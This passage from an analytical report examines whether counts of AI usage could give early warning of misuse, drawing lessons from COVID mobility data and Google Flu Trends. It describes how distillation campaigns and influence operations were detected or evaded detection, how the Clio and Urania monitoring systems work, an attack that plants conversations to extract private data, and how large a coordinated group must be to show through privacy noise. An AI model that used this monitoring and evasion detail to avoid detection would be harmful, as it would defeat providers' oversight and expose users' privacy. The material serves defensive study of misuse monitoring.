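The credible intervals overlap, so a 1% change in travel was associated with about the same change in transmission in autumn as in spring. People cut travel less in the second wave, and transmission fell less. This is good evidence that the relationship held in Switzerland after the first wave, although the study describes it as an association, not as proof that travel caused the change.

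It is weaker evidence that someone could have used the spring formula to make forecasts in autumn, because the researchers fitted a separate model to each wave, with its own constants. Suppose masks had halved transmission by autumn at every level of travel. A 1% fall in travel would still lower the reproduction number by the same percentage as in spring, but a forecaster who kept the spring constants would predict a reproduction number twice as high as the real one.

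The model showed no significant effect of travel when fitted to the months between the waves. There were few cases in this period, which makes the reproduction number hard to estimate. A more basic problem is that the autumn wave came about three months after travel had recovered. Daily distances had returned to about their February level by July and stayed there until October, with no new surge just before the wave. Travel fell once the wave was under way, which could have helped to show that transmission was slowing but came too late to warn of the wave.

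### Weaker links in other countries

Nouvellet, Bhatia and colleagues (2021), in *Reduction in mobility and COVID-19 transmission*, looked for such changes in 52 countries, using movement data from Apple and Google and counts of deaths up to 25 October 2020. Their formula was:

log R = log R₀ − β(1 − m)

Here m is mobility as a share of its highest level before the pandemic, R₀ is the reproduction number at that level, and β measures how strongly transmission depends on mobility. The researchers compared a version with fixed values of R₀ and β with one in which both could change once, on a date estimated from the data. The second version fitted clearly better in 42 of the 52 countries.

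*Estimating the effect of mobility on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* describes the relationship in these 42 countries after May 2020 as dampened, non-significant or even reversed. Across the countries with a change, the median share of the variation in transmission explained by mobility fell from 74% to 30%. In the United Kingdom it fell from 98% to 69%, so mobility still explained most of the variation there.

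The change also raised the level of mobility at which the epidemic began to grow. In the United Kingdom, mobility at first had to be 43% below its earlier peak to bring the reproduction number under 1. Later, a reduction of 18% was enough, probably because people were taking other precautions. If mobility was then 30% below the peak, a forecaster still using the early formula would have warned of a growing epidemic when it was shrinking.

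Even with updated formulas, Nouvellet and colleagues could estimate a clear threshold for only 16 countries at the end of their study. In 12 of these, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, they still could not tell from mobility whether the epidemic was under control. They concluded that forecasters needed to know more about what else drove transmission before relying on mobility.

Studies of the United States found a similar pattern. *Estimating the effect of mobility on SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports that Badr and colleagues found a strong correlation between daily trips and case growth in the first wave, but that Badr and Gardner did not find it in later periods. One Health Trust (2020) describes another analysis in which the correlation weakened after the first shutdowns. The researchers suggested that phone data captured only part of what people did to keep their distance.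 Apple studied counties with 99.7% of the US population and found that even the strong early association was not robust outside large metropolitan areas.

Masks may explain some of the change. In *Correlations of mobility and Covid-19 transmission in global data*, Bergman and Fishman (2023) studied 99 countries and found that the link between mobility and transmission weakened over the summer of 2020, especially in Europe and Asia. It was also weaker where governments required face coverings. Wearing a mask on a train makes a passenger less likely to infect others without changing the trip that mobility data record.

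These findings are compatible with the stable Swiss estimates, because the Swiss study compared two periods when the virus was spreading widely and people were cutting their travel, while the other studies include the quieter months between. Delussu and colleagues found that movement data were more informative about cases between September 2020 and January 2021, when all four of their countries restricted movement again, than over the whole study period. The link seems to have been strongest when governments were changing travel and other contact at the same time.

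### Google Flu Trends

Indicators had drifted before COVID-19. One example is Google Flu Trends, which in November 2008 began using people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the estimates were available one to two weeks before the official figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

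*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google built Flu Trends. Google compared the 50 million most common searches with official flu figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates explained 91% of the variation in the national figures for those years, but 64% in live use. For New York, the share fell from 89% to 3%.

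Google Flu Trends first failed seriously in spring 2009, when it missed the first wave of the pandemic caused by a new flu virus, H1N1. Its estimate of the extra illness was 3% of the official one. Google updated the model that September, using data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). The new version explained 94% of the variation in the years used to fit it but 73% afterwards. In the 2012–13 season, it overestimated the extra illness by a factor of 2.7, and it put the start of the season eight weeks too early and the peak three weeks too late.

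The correlation with official figures stayed high in both failures. The original model's estimates explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the national figures within the spring 2009 wave, and the updated model's explained 90% in 2012–13. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together. It can be nearly perfect when one is far too low or too high, so checking it alone would not have revealed either failure.

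*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) argues that the large errors were mostly avoidable. Google had so many searches to choose from that some were bound to match the flu figures despite being unrelated to flu. Its developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is played during flu season. Google also kept changing its search engine. It began suggesting related searches in 2011 and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms in 2012. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in illness. An AI provider could distort its own counts in the same way by adding a button that suggests follow-up questions.

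From August 2011 to September 2013, Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Their average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from old CDC figures. Combining the two and correcting for recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23. The search data were still useful, but someone had to keep recalibrating the estimates against official figures. Google stopped publishing them in 2015. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* considers the system's bad reputation partly undeserved, because the best-known criticism followed a season with much larger errors than earlier ones.

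### When mobility worked, and how its decay showed

Mobility predicted COVID-19 cases best in spring 2020, when many governments cut travel and other contact sharply within a few weeks. The drop in mobility was large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Epidemiologists already understood why less contact would mean fewer cases, and daily case counts, though incomplete, were good enough to measure the relationship.

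The movement data alone could not show that mobility had become a weaker predictor, since a phone company could count trips just as accurately in August as in March. Researchers noticed the change only by comparing predictions with outcomes. Mobility explained less of the variation, and the threshold for a growing epidemic moved. Google Flu Trends erred in the same direction for two years, which researchers could detect only because they had the CDC's slower figures to compare it with.

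## Choosing which misuse to watch for and what to count

Persson and colleagues already had a harm to study and a measure of it, because the epidemic was under way and the government was counting cases. An AI provider has to name a harm, find an outcome series that records it, and pick a usage count that should change before that series does.

It is safer to decide which harm to watch for before deciding what to count. A provider that searched thousands of usage counts for ones that rose before past incidents would find some that did so by chance, as Google did when it looked for search terms that matched past flu data.

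### What else can move a count

The table compares five candidates. Prompts have a repeated structure if they follow the same template, even if the details differ. Software automatically adds a classifier flag to a request that looks like misuse, and a refusal is a request that the model declines to answer. The harmless causes are plausible examples, and a provider would have to use its own records to measure how much each one matters.

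| Count | Harmless events that could raise it | Misuse it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Volume per topic | A news event, the start of a school term, a model that does the task better | Requests that look like ordinary work or fall under many topics |
| New accounts | A model launch, a free trial, a university buying access for its students | Operators who use old or stolen accounts |
| Repeated prompt structures | One company's software, a prompt that spreads on social media, a class doing the same assignment | Small groups whose staff write each prompt by hand |
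| Classifier flags | An updated classifier, security researchers testing a new model | Misuse that looks harmless in any single conversation |
| Refusals | A stricter model, curious users testing its limits after a news story | Requests that the model is willing to answer |

School terms are the easiest of these events to allow for, because they start on known dates each year. News events are irregular, but an analyst can check the headlines. If the Polish parcel count jumps two days after postal workers announce a strike, the extra accounts probably belong to shops with worried customers.

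Model launches are harder, because one launch can move all five counts. New users sign up, existing users try new tasks, and the new model may refuse different requests from the old one. The provider may also change its classifiers at the same time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company strengthened its classifiers against illicit distillation alongside the launch of Claude Fable 5. But a provider cannot ignore the weeks after a launch, because misuse may also move to the new model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes a campaign by the Chinese AI company MiniMax that redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

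Another weakness of flags and refusals is that they depend on the provider's software as well as on what users do. If a provider replaces a classifier that catches 40% of some kind of misuse with one that catches 80%, flags for real misuse double even if the amount of misuse stays the same. Swiss case counts had a similar problem, because a canton that tested more people found more cases. A provider could reduce the problem in its own counts by running both classifiers side by side for a few weeks and measuring the difference.

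Some large operations would hardly affect these two counts. In its September report, Anthropic describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to play the people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, so refusals would have stayed low. The volume of role-play, or the number of accounts with nearly the same instructions, would have been more likely to reveal the operation.

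Counting new accounts can also fail, because attackers do not always need to open one. Hackers described in the same report stole a company's API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Repeated prompt structures come closest of the five to measuring coordination, because people who don't know each other rarely write the same detailed instructions. But most repetition is harmless, since any company that builds a product on an AI model sends the same template thousands of times a day. The count is more useful if it includes only templates that appear in many accounts with no declared connection, and more useful still if most of those accounts are new. These restrictions would exclude a single company's software, though a popular prompt on social media could still raise the count.

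### Illicit distillation, the most favourable case

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Illicit distillation means covertly collecting a model's answers at scale, without authorisation, to train another model.

It suits an early-warning system better than most misuse does. Training takes a large number of answers, so a campaign can't easily stay small. The company also has to collect the answers and then train the model before releasing it. This creates a delay for the same kind of reason that the incubation period did in Switzerland. The release is usually public and has a date.

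In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and the model's answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are the totals divided by the length of each period.

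| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

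Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. It peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. Few people could type that many requests in a day, but a company's software could easily send them. Even 3 million exchanges a day might not stand out, depending on Claude's total traffic and how much it varies.

Other campaigns spread their requests more thinly. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. A limit on each account's volume would not have caught this. Counting requests by topic might not have either, because they came from real customers' ordinary use. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, added nothing to the provider's traffic when it bought records of conversations that people had already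 had with Claude through other services.

#### How Anthropic found the campaigns

Anthropic writes in its February disclosure that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. It describes large numbers of similar prompts that focused on a few abilities, such as coding, and came through hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. By September, Anthropic was using metadata to find accounts that belonged to proxy services, which resell access to people in countries where it does not offer Claude. It was also using classifiers to recognise requests made for distillation.

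A provider could still measure several of these signals as group statistics by counting prompts per topic, templates that recur across accounts, and payment cards used by many accounts. But the February disclosure does not explain whether investigators first noticed a campaign through a change in such a count or through a few suspicious accounts. It shows that the campaigns left traces in volume and repetition, which is weaker evidence than a case where a change in the counts alerted investigators.

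Anthropic needed individual records to find out who was responsible, which daily totals alone could not have shown. It compared internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the campaign with the company's public product plans.

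The MiniMax case comes closest to a successful early warning. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. The disclosure gives no date for the detection or the release, so the lead time could have been days or months.

Model releases would also be hard to turn into a good outcome series. A release date does not show whose answers the model was trained on, and companies release models often, with or without distillation. If a company releases one every two months, any surge in its use of Claude will come within two months of a release, even if the two are unrelated.

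#### Whose figures these are

Anthropic produced all these totals itself, by counting the exchanges and deciding which accounts belonged to which company. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because they do not have the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since the companies are its competitors and it used the campaigns in its February disclosure to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. The figures may still be right, and the help from other companies makes them more credible, but an error in grouping accounts could change a total considerably.

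*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction to the February accusations. Commentators pointed out that Anthropic had faced accusations over how it collected its own training data, and had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books. This criticism concerns hypocrisy and doesn't dispute Anthropic's figures. Neither the article nor the February disclosure includes a reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, and Anthropic's account of the Alibaba campaign includes none from Alibaba, so this report lacks the accused companies' side.

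### Misuse that produces no surge

Influence operations can do harm with very little AI use. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned, one from Russia and one from Iran. Both groups worked through people or organisations that only appeared to be independent.

The Russian group targeted Latin America. It controlled a research organisation called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seemed to be the employees' own research (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create material for the campaign (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian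 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

They did create some. Antoniuk mentions fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and at least some of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond. A forged document might take a dozen requests to write, and the provider's statistics would contain only those dozen requests even if a million people read it.

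The Iranian group pitched articles to news sites under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026, or about six a month. The group also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which were probably the easiest part of its work to count. But the comments attracted little attention, while one of the sites that ran its articles had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook. A provider that watched for bulk comments would have been watching the less effective part of the operation.

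Other statistics would not have helped much. Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location, so a count by country would have placed them elsewhere. The Russian operators wrote their prompts mostly in Russian, as do many ordinary users outside Russia, so a count by language would have done little to single them out. Reports to a manager may be typical of influence operations, since OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group that used ChatGPT to write and edit its work reports. But such reports are also among the most common things people write at work, so counting them reveals almost nothing about an operation, even though reading one may reveal a lot.

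#### Hacking falls in between

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, which hackers usually do before an attack. Only 54 had used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. A rise in preparation could therefore give early warning of a rise in attacks.

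But the gap may be closing. In the second half of the year, tool development became 12% less frequent, while searching for user accounts on a target's systems became 8.9% more frequent. By September, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described, and that one intruder had gone from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they may not be typical, but a count that is ready the next morning comes too late for attacks like these.

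Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it was, based on who the hacker was, how much Claude had contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The number of different techniques an account used was only weakly related to its score. A count that treats every account alike would give the most dangerous hacker the same weight as a beginner.

### The missing outcome series

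AI misuse has no equivalent of the daily Swiss case counts, in which a positive test meant much the same thing in Geneva as in Zurich. The two main substitutes are counts of the accounts that providers ban and of the incidents that victims report.

#### Bans

The number of bans depends on how hard a provider looks for misuse. If it hires twice as many investigators, it will probably ban more accounts even if the amount of misuse stays the same. The study by Guru and colleagues also covers only 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking that year, chosen because they had enough detail to classify.

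The share of these accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also see a real change, because more hackers were asking for help with work inside networks they had already entered. The rise is reasonable evidence that the banned accounts had changed, but much weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that more hackers are using AI, because a selected set of accounts can't show the total number.

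Bans have another defect if the provider uses its counts to decide where to investigate. Suppose the Polish parcel count jumps, investigators look at the accounts behind it, and they ban 30 of them a week later. An analyst who compares bans with the usage count will find a lead time of seven days, but the provider's own investigation produced that delay. If the investigators had looked at accounts in Portuguese that week, bans would have risen there instead.

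#### Incident reports

Reports from victims do not depend on the provider's efforts, but they come late and rarely show whether the attacker used AI. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figures that could be compared with a daily count of AI use.

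Public evidence of the rise in attacks arrived slowly. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that no rise in cyberattacks had yet appeared to match the record number of software fixes. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks back to September. These statements are about slightly different things and could all be true, but anyone relying on them would have learned only in late November of a change that began in September. Because a rise in attacks takes so long to become known, an indicator of AI use could be useful even if it rose only when the attacks did.

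The NCSC also found that attackers were using cheap open models or illegal resellers of access. An open model can run on the attacker's own computer, where no provider records anything. Part of the rise would therefore be missing from every provider's statistics, however well designed. The Swiss phone data, by contrast, included nearly everyone whose travel mattered.

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access, lists 166 reports in April 2026, rising gradually to 303 in September, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October.

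An early-warning system should give notice of a jump of this size, but the figures don't show what caused it. The commission does not record whether attackers used AI, and *Double Trouble* reports only that AI is thought to have helped in many cases. The time limit for reporting starts when a company discovers a leak, which can be hours or months after the break-in. The figures are also preliminary and leave out sectors such as finance and telecommunications that report through other authorities.

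One attack can also produce several reports. The commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same leak. The problem is larger when many companies depend on the same supplier. On 13 November, a cyberattack on a single Japanese data service led to leaks affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, this attack alone would add more reports to the series than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October. An analyst could mistake that increase for a wave of attacks, and might then find a rise in AI use a week or two earlier that seemed to predict it.

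#### An untested relationship

None of these disclosures and statistics compares a count of AI use with a later record of harm, as Persson and colleagues compared trips with later COVID-19 cases. Guru and colleagues describe what banned accounts did but don't test whether any measure of their activity rose before attacks increased. The claim that usage statistics can predict misuse is therefore supported only by a plausible mechanism and individual examples such as MiniMax.

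A provider could build a better outcome series by keeping its investigative effort constant. Each day, its investigators would pick the same number of requests at random, examine the accounts that sent them, and record how many of those accounts belonged to a coordinated operation. A rise in that number would be more likely to reflect a rise in misuse, because the investigators would not be looking harder or using the usage counts to decide where to look. The method resembles using the share of COVID-19 tests that are positive instead of the number of cases.

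Usage statistics would give far better warning of some harms than of others. If a provider handled 100 million requests a day and examined 1,000 of them, a campaign as large as Alibaba's at its peak would account for about 30 of those, enough to measure from day to day. An influence operation that sent 20 requests a day would appear in the sample about once every 14 years.

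## Grouping conversations without exposing users

Swisscom could count trips by a fixed rule because every phone signal comes with a time and a place. Conversations with an AI model don't come labelled by topic, so software has to read and sort them before a provider can count, for example, requests for messages about missed parcels. The best-documented system for this is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024.

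### From free text to clusters

Clio begins by extracting facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, its length or what the user wants. Ordinary code can count the messages, but a small language model has to summarise the request. In an example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user asks for a caption for a video on why small businesses should use video marketing, and the model summarises the request in one sentence.

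An embedding model then turns each summary into a long list of numbers, like coordinates on a map, so that summaries with similar meanings are close together. Clio groups them with an algorithm called k-means, where k is the number of groups and can be in the thousands. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

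A larger language model reads a sample of summaries from each group, or cluster, and writes a title and a short description for it. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The caption request ends up in a cluster about social media captions, which belongs to a broader one about digital marketing. Analysts can browse the clusters on a map and colour them by size, language or growth rate.

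Grouping conversations by meaning helps an early-warning system because nobody has to think of a category in advance, and because rewording a request does not hide it as easily as it would from software that looks for matching text.

Anthropic added four layers of privacy protection:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
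3. The model that describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another model audits the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

None of these layers gives a mathematical guarantee. Anthropic considered differential privacy difficult to apply to rich written descriptions, so it combined several imperfect protections and tested the result.

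### Clio's accuracy, privacy and cost

To test accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio sorted them into 20 broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the artificial conversations less realistic. The 84% figure is more relevant to finding misuse, but that test also used broad categories, and detecting parcel fraud would need a narrow one.

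Staff also checked samples of real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

For the privacy test, a language model rated material from 5,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, which Anthropic counts as private. After the summary step the share was about 1.5%, and no cluster description scored below 4. The same model had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but Anthropic had created most of the private examples in that test by inserting invented names, addresses and similar details into descriptions. Such details are easier to recognise than a combination of ordinary facts that fits only one person.

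Anthropic estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, of which $45 went on the summaries. At those 2024 prices, grouping a million conversations a day would cost a provider about $490 a day.

However, the clusters are unreliable for daily counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. One topic may be split across several clusters, and a small topic may share a cluster with unrelated ones. If a cluster of parcel messages grows from 400 conversations on Monday to 650 on Tuesday, the algorithm may simply have grouped the conversations differently.

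Anthropic recommends a classifier with fixed categories for measuring how common something is. A provider could use clusters to discover a new kind of request, define a category for it, and count the requests in that category every day. It could also run the classifier on older conversations, if it still has them, to establish a baseline.

The cluster descriptions also tend to overstate harm, partly because Clio's instructions favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly. This helps investigators who want to miss as little as possible, but counting alarming titles would overestimate misuse.

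### What changes when Clio looks for misuse

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it switches off two of the four privacy layers: the minimum cluster sizes and the audit of the descriptions. Authorised staff can also link the results back to individual accounts. In this mode, Clio is a form of account-level monitoring, so its successes against misuse do not show that anonymous statistics would have been enough.

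Anthropic describes three such successes. One was the spam network mentioned earlier, in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

In each case, designated members of Anthropic's Trust and Safety team who had permission to read flagged conversations reviewed the suspicious cluster. Anthropic removed the accounts only after investigating them. It does not ban users just for appearing in a suspicious cluster, because a cluster can include innocent users.

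The spam and role-play clusters were large and covered many accounts, so they would probably have met a minimum size and appeared in anonymous statistics too. But a large cluster of requests for search keywords looks like ordinary marketing, and investigators had to examine the accounts to learn that they were working together. The resellers might not have appeared at all, since "several" accounts may be too few to meet the minimum.

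Anthropic also used Clio after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and in the months before that year's US elections. For the elections, it selected conversations about US politics and voting, then clustered only those. Such a filter makes smaller patterns visible because they are no longer mixed with millions of unrelated conversations. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

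#### Why rare misuse stays hidden

Even without minimum group sizes, Clio would not reliably find rare misuse. Anthropic says Clio identifies only patterns across many conversations and could miss a single example of extreme misuse.

If an influence operation needs 12 conversations to produce a forged document, and Clio analyses a random 1% of all conversations, the chance that the sample includes any of the 12 is about 11%. If one is included, k-means will still assign it to the nearest cluster, perhaps one about editing official letters. The model that describes the cluster reads only a sample of its summaries, nearly all of them harmless, and gives the cluster a harmless title.

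### An audit and an attack

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers study its output. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) reported in August, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote their own questions. Each group received aggregated answers from about 250,000 conversations, but not the conversations themselves.

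Some of the resulting clusters described prohibited uses, and Anthropic passes such findings to its safety team in aggregated form. The version with full privacy protection can therefore provide some leads on misuse. Outsiders see slightly less, because Anthropic altered or removed clusters that described how users got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of the clusters in each study.

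Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the clusters. They had two weeks and did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

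Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report a less reassuring result in *CLIOPATRA*. They built a local copy of Clio and simulated an outside attacker who plants conversations in the data to learn about one user. The targets were 100 artificial medical conversations, mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

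With Claude models running the system, the attacker could confidently name a disease for 17% of the targets and was right every time. With Qwen, a family of open models, the attacker could do so for 65%, and 98% of those answers were correct. The attack became much harder as the data grew. Among 100,000 conversations, it succeeded for only 2% of targets with the Claude models, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

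Annamalai and colleagues ran the final privacy audit on 163 cluster descriptions from which they had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the best possible privacy score. The reasons in the auditing model's output were that age and gender are common information and that the descriptions contained no names.

This is consistent with the Imperial College audit, which examined clusters that Anthropic had already produced and did not test planted conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. An attacker would not know the researchers' question or the sample dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in a random sample of a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that users' privacy should not depend on the attack being impractical, since Anthropic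 reports operators who send Claude millions of requests.

Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for an occasional study but weaker for an early-warning system, which would repeat the same questions every day. An attacker would then know both the questions and the dates. Anthropic also relies on each study using its own sample and period, and says it would reconsider the risk if it supported research that follows usage over time.

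### Systems with a mathematical guarantee

Google has tried to avoid relying on a language model to leave out private details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that resembles Clio but adds noise at several steps to provide differential privacy. It chooses the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes each description from the most common keywords alone. The privacy guarantee holds even if a model ignores its instructions, because private details can reach the description only through the noisy counts.

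Urania's formal privacy protection reduces the detail in its results. Liu and colleagues compared its topics with those of a simplified version of Clio that had no formal protection. Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics. At the weakest privacy setting they tested, it covered 72%, and at the strongest only 8%, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting has a total ε of at least 4, which is not especially strict. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared, so a provider could not assume that a new kind of fraud would still appear.

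The gain in privacy was harder to see in practice. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports a test in which an attacker tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect success. The attack was weak against both systems, so Urania's main advantage is that its guarantee also covers untried attacks. Annamalai and colleagues found that Urania made the extracted diseases much less reliable at ε = 25. At ε = 50, a very weak guarantee, some of the attacks still worked.

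Google has since used Urania on real data. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They sorted these into about 800 clusters, dropped any with fewer than 50 conversations, and report a total ε of at most 0.04 for all their statistics. This shows that large-scale analysis with a strict guarantee is possible, but it was a single study of a 90-day period. The researchers also removed conversations that did not fit their categories and, for social uses, kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew about, whereas an early-warning system would need to keep unfamiliar clusters.

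Another Google system also protects the data from Google itself. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how phones encrypt data and send it to a sealed part of a server's processor. Only approved software can decrypt the data. This software sorts the data into categories, limits each contribution, adds noise and releases the totals. Outsiders can check the published code. Google uses the system in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on its Pixel phones, to count topics such as reminders and business meetings. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) gives ε = 1 per user for one set of these counts.

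This is close to the opposite of Clio's safety mode. If a category in Recorder suddenly tripled, Google could see the rise but could not open the records to find out who had caused it. A provider that used such a system for all its data could still warn banks about a surge in parcel messages, but could not use that data to ban the accounts responsible.

### What noise does to a coordinated group

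How well a coordinated group shows up through the noise depends on its size, on ε and on how much each account can add to the count.

Suppose a provider publishes one count, once, and each account can add at most c to it. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale must be c/ε to hide any one account, which gives it a standard deviation of:

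noise = √2 × c/ε

If m accounts work together and each contributes the full c, they add m × c to the count. Dividing this by the noise gives the strength of their signal:

signal = (m × c) / (√2 × c/ε) = m × ε/√2

The cap c cancels out. For the 3,500 accounts in Alibaba's campaign and ε = 1, the signal is about 2,475 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise doesn't hide the campaign. With five accounts and ε = 0.1, the signal is 0.35 times the standard deviation, and nobody could tell the group from noise.

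A group needs at least five accounts at ε = 1, or 43 at ε = 0.1, to produce a signal of three standard deviations. It may need to be larger, because daily variation in ordinary use can hide much larger groups than the noise does.

#### The cost of repeated and multiple counts

Because the ε values of successive releases add up, a provider that wants a total ε of 1 for a month of 30 daily counts can use an ε of only 1/30 per day. The smallest group that reaches three standard deviations on a single day then rises from 5 accounts to 128. If the same total covers a year, it rises to 1,549. More refined methods can reduce this increase but not eliminate it. The provider could also reset the total every month, but the guarantee would then weaken for anyone who stays a customer.

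Cheu and colleagues control the privacy loss by limiting how many published results can use the same upload. This works well for separate daily counts of new data, but it protects individual uploads rather than everything a person does over a year. Liu and colleagues list continuous use as an unsolved problem for Urania.

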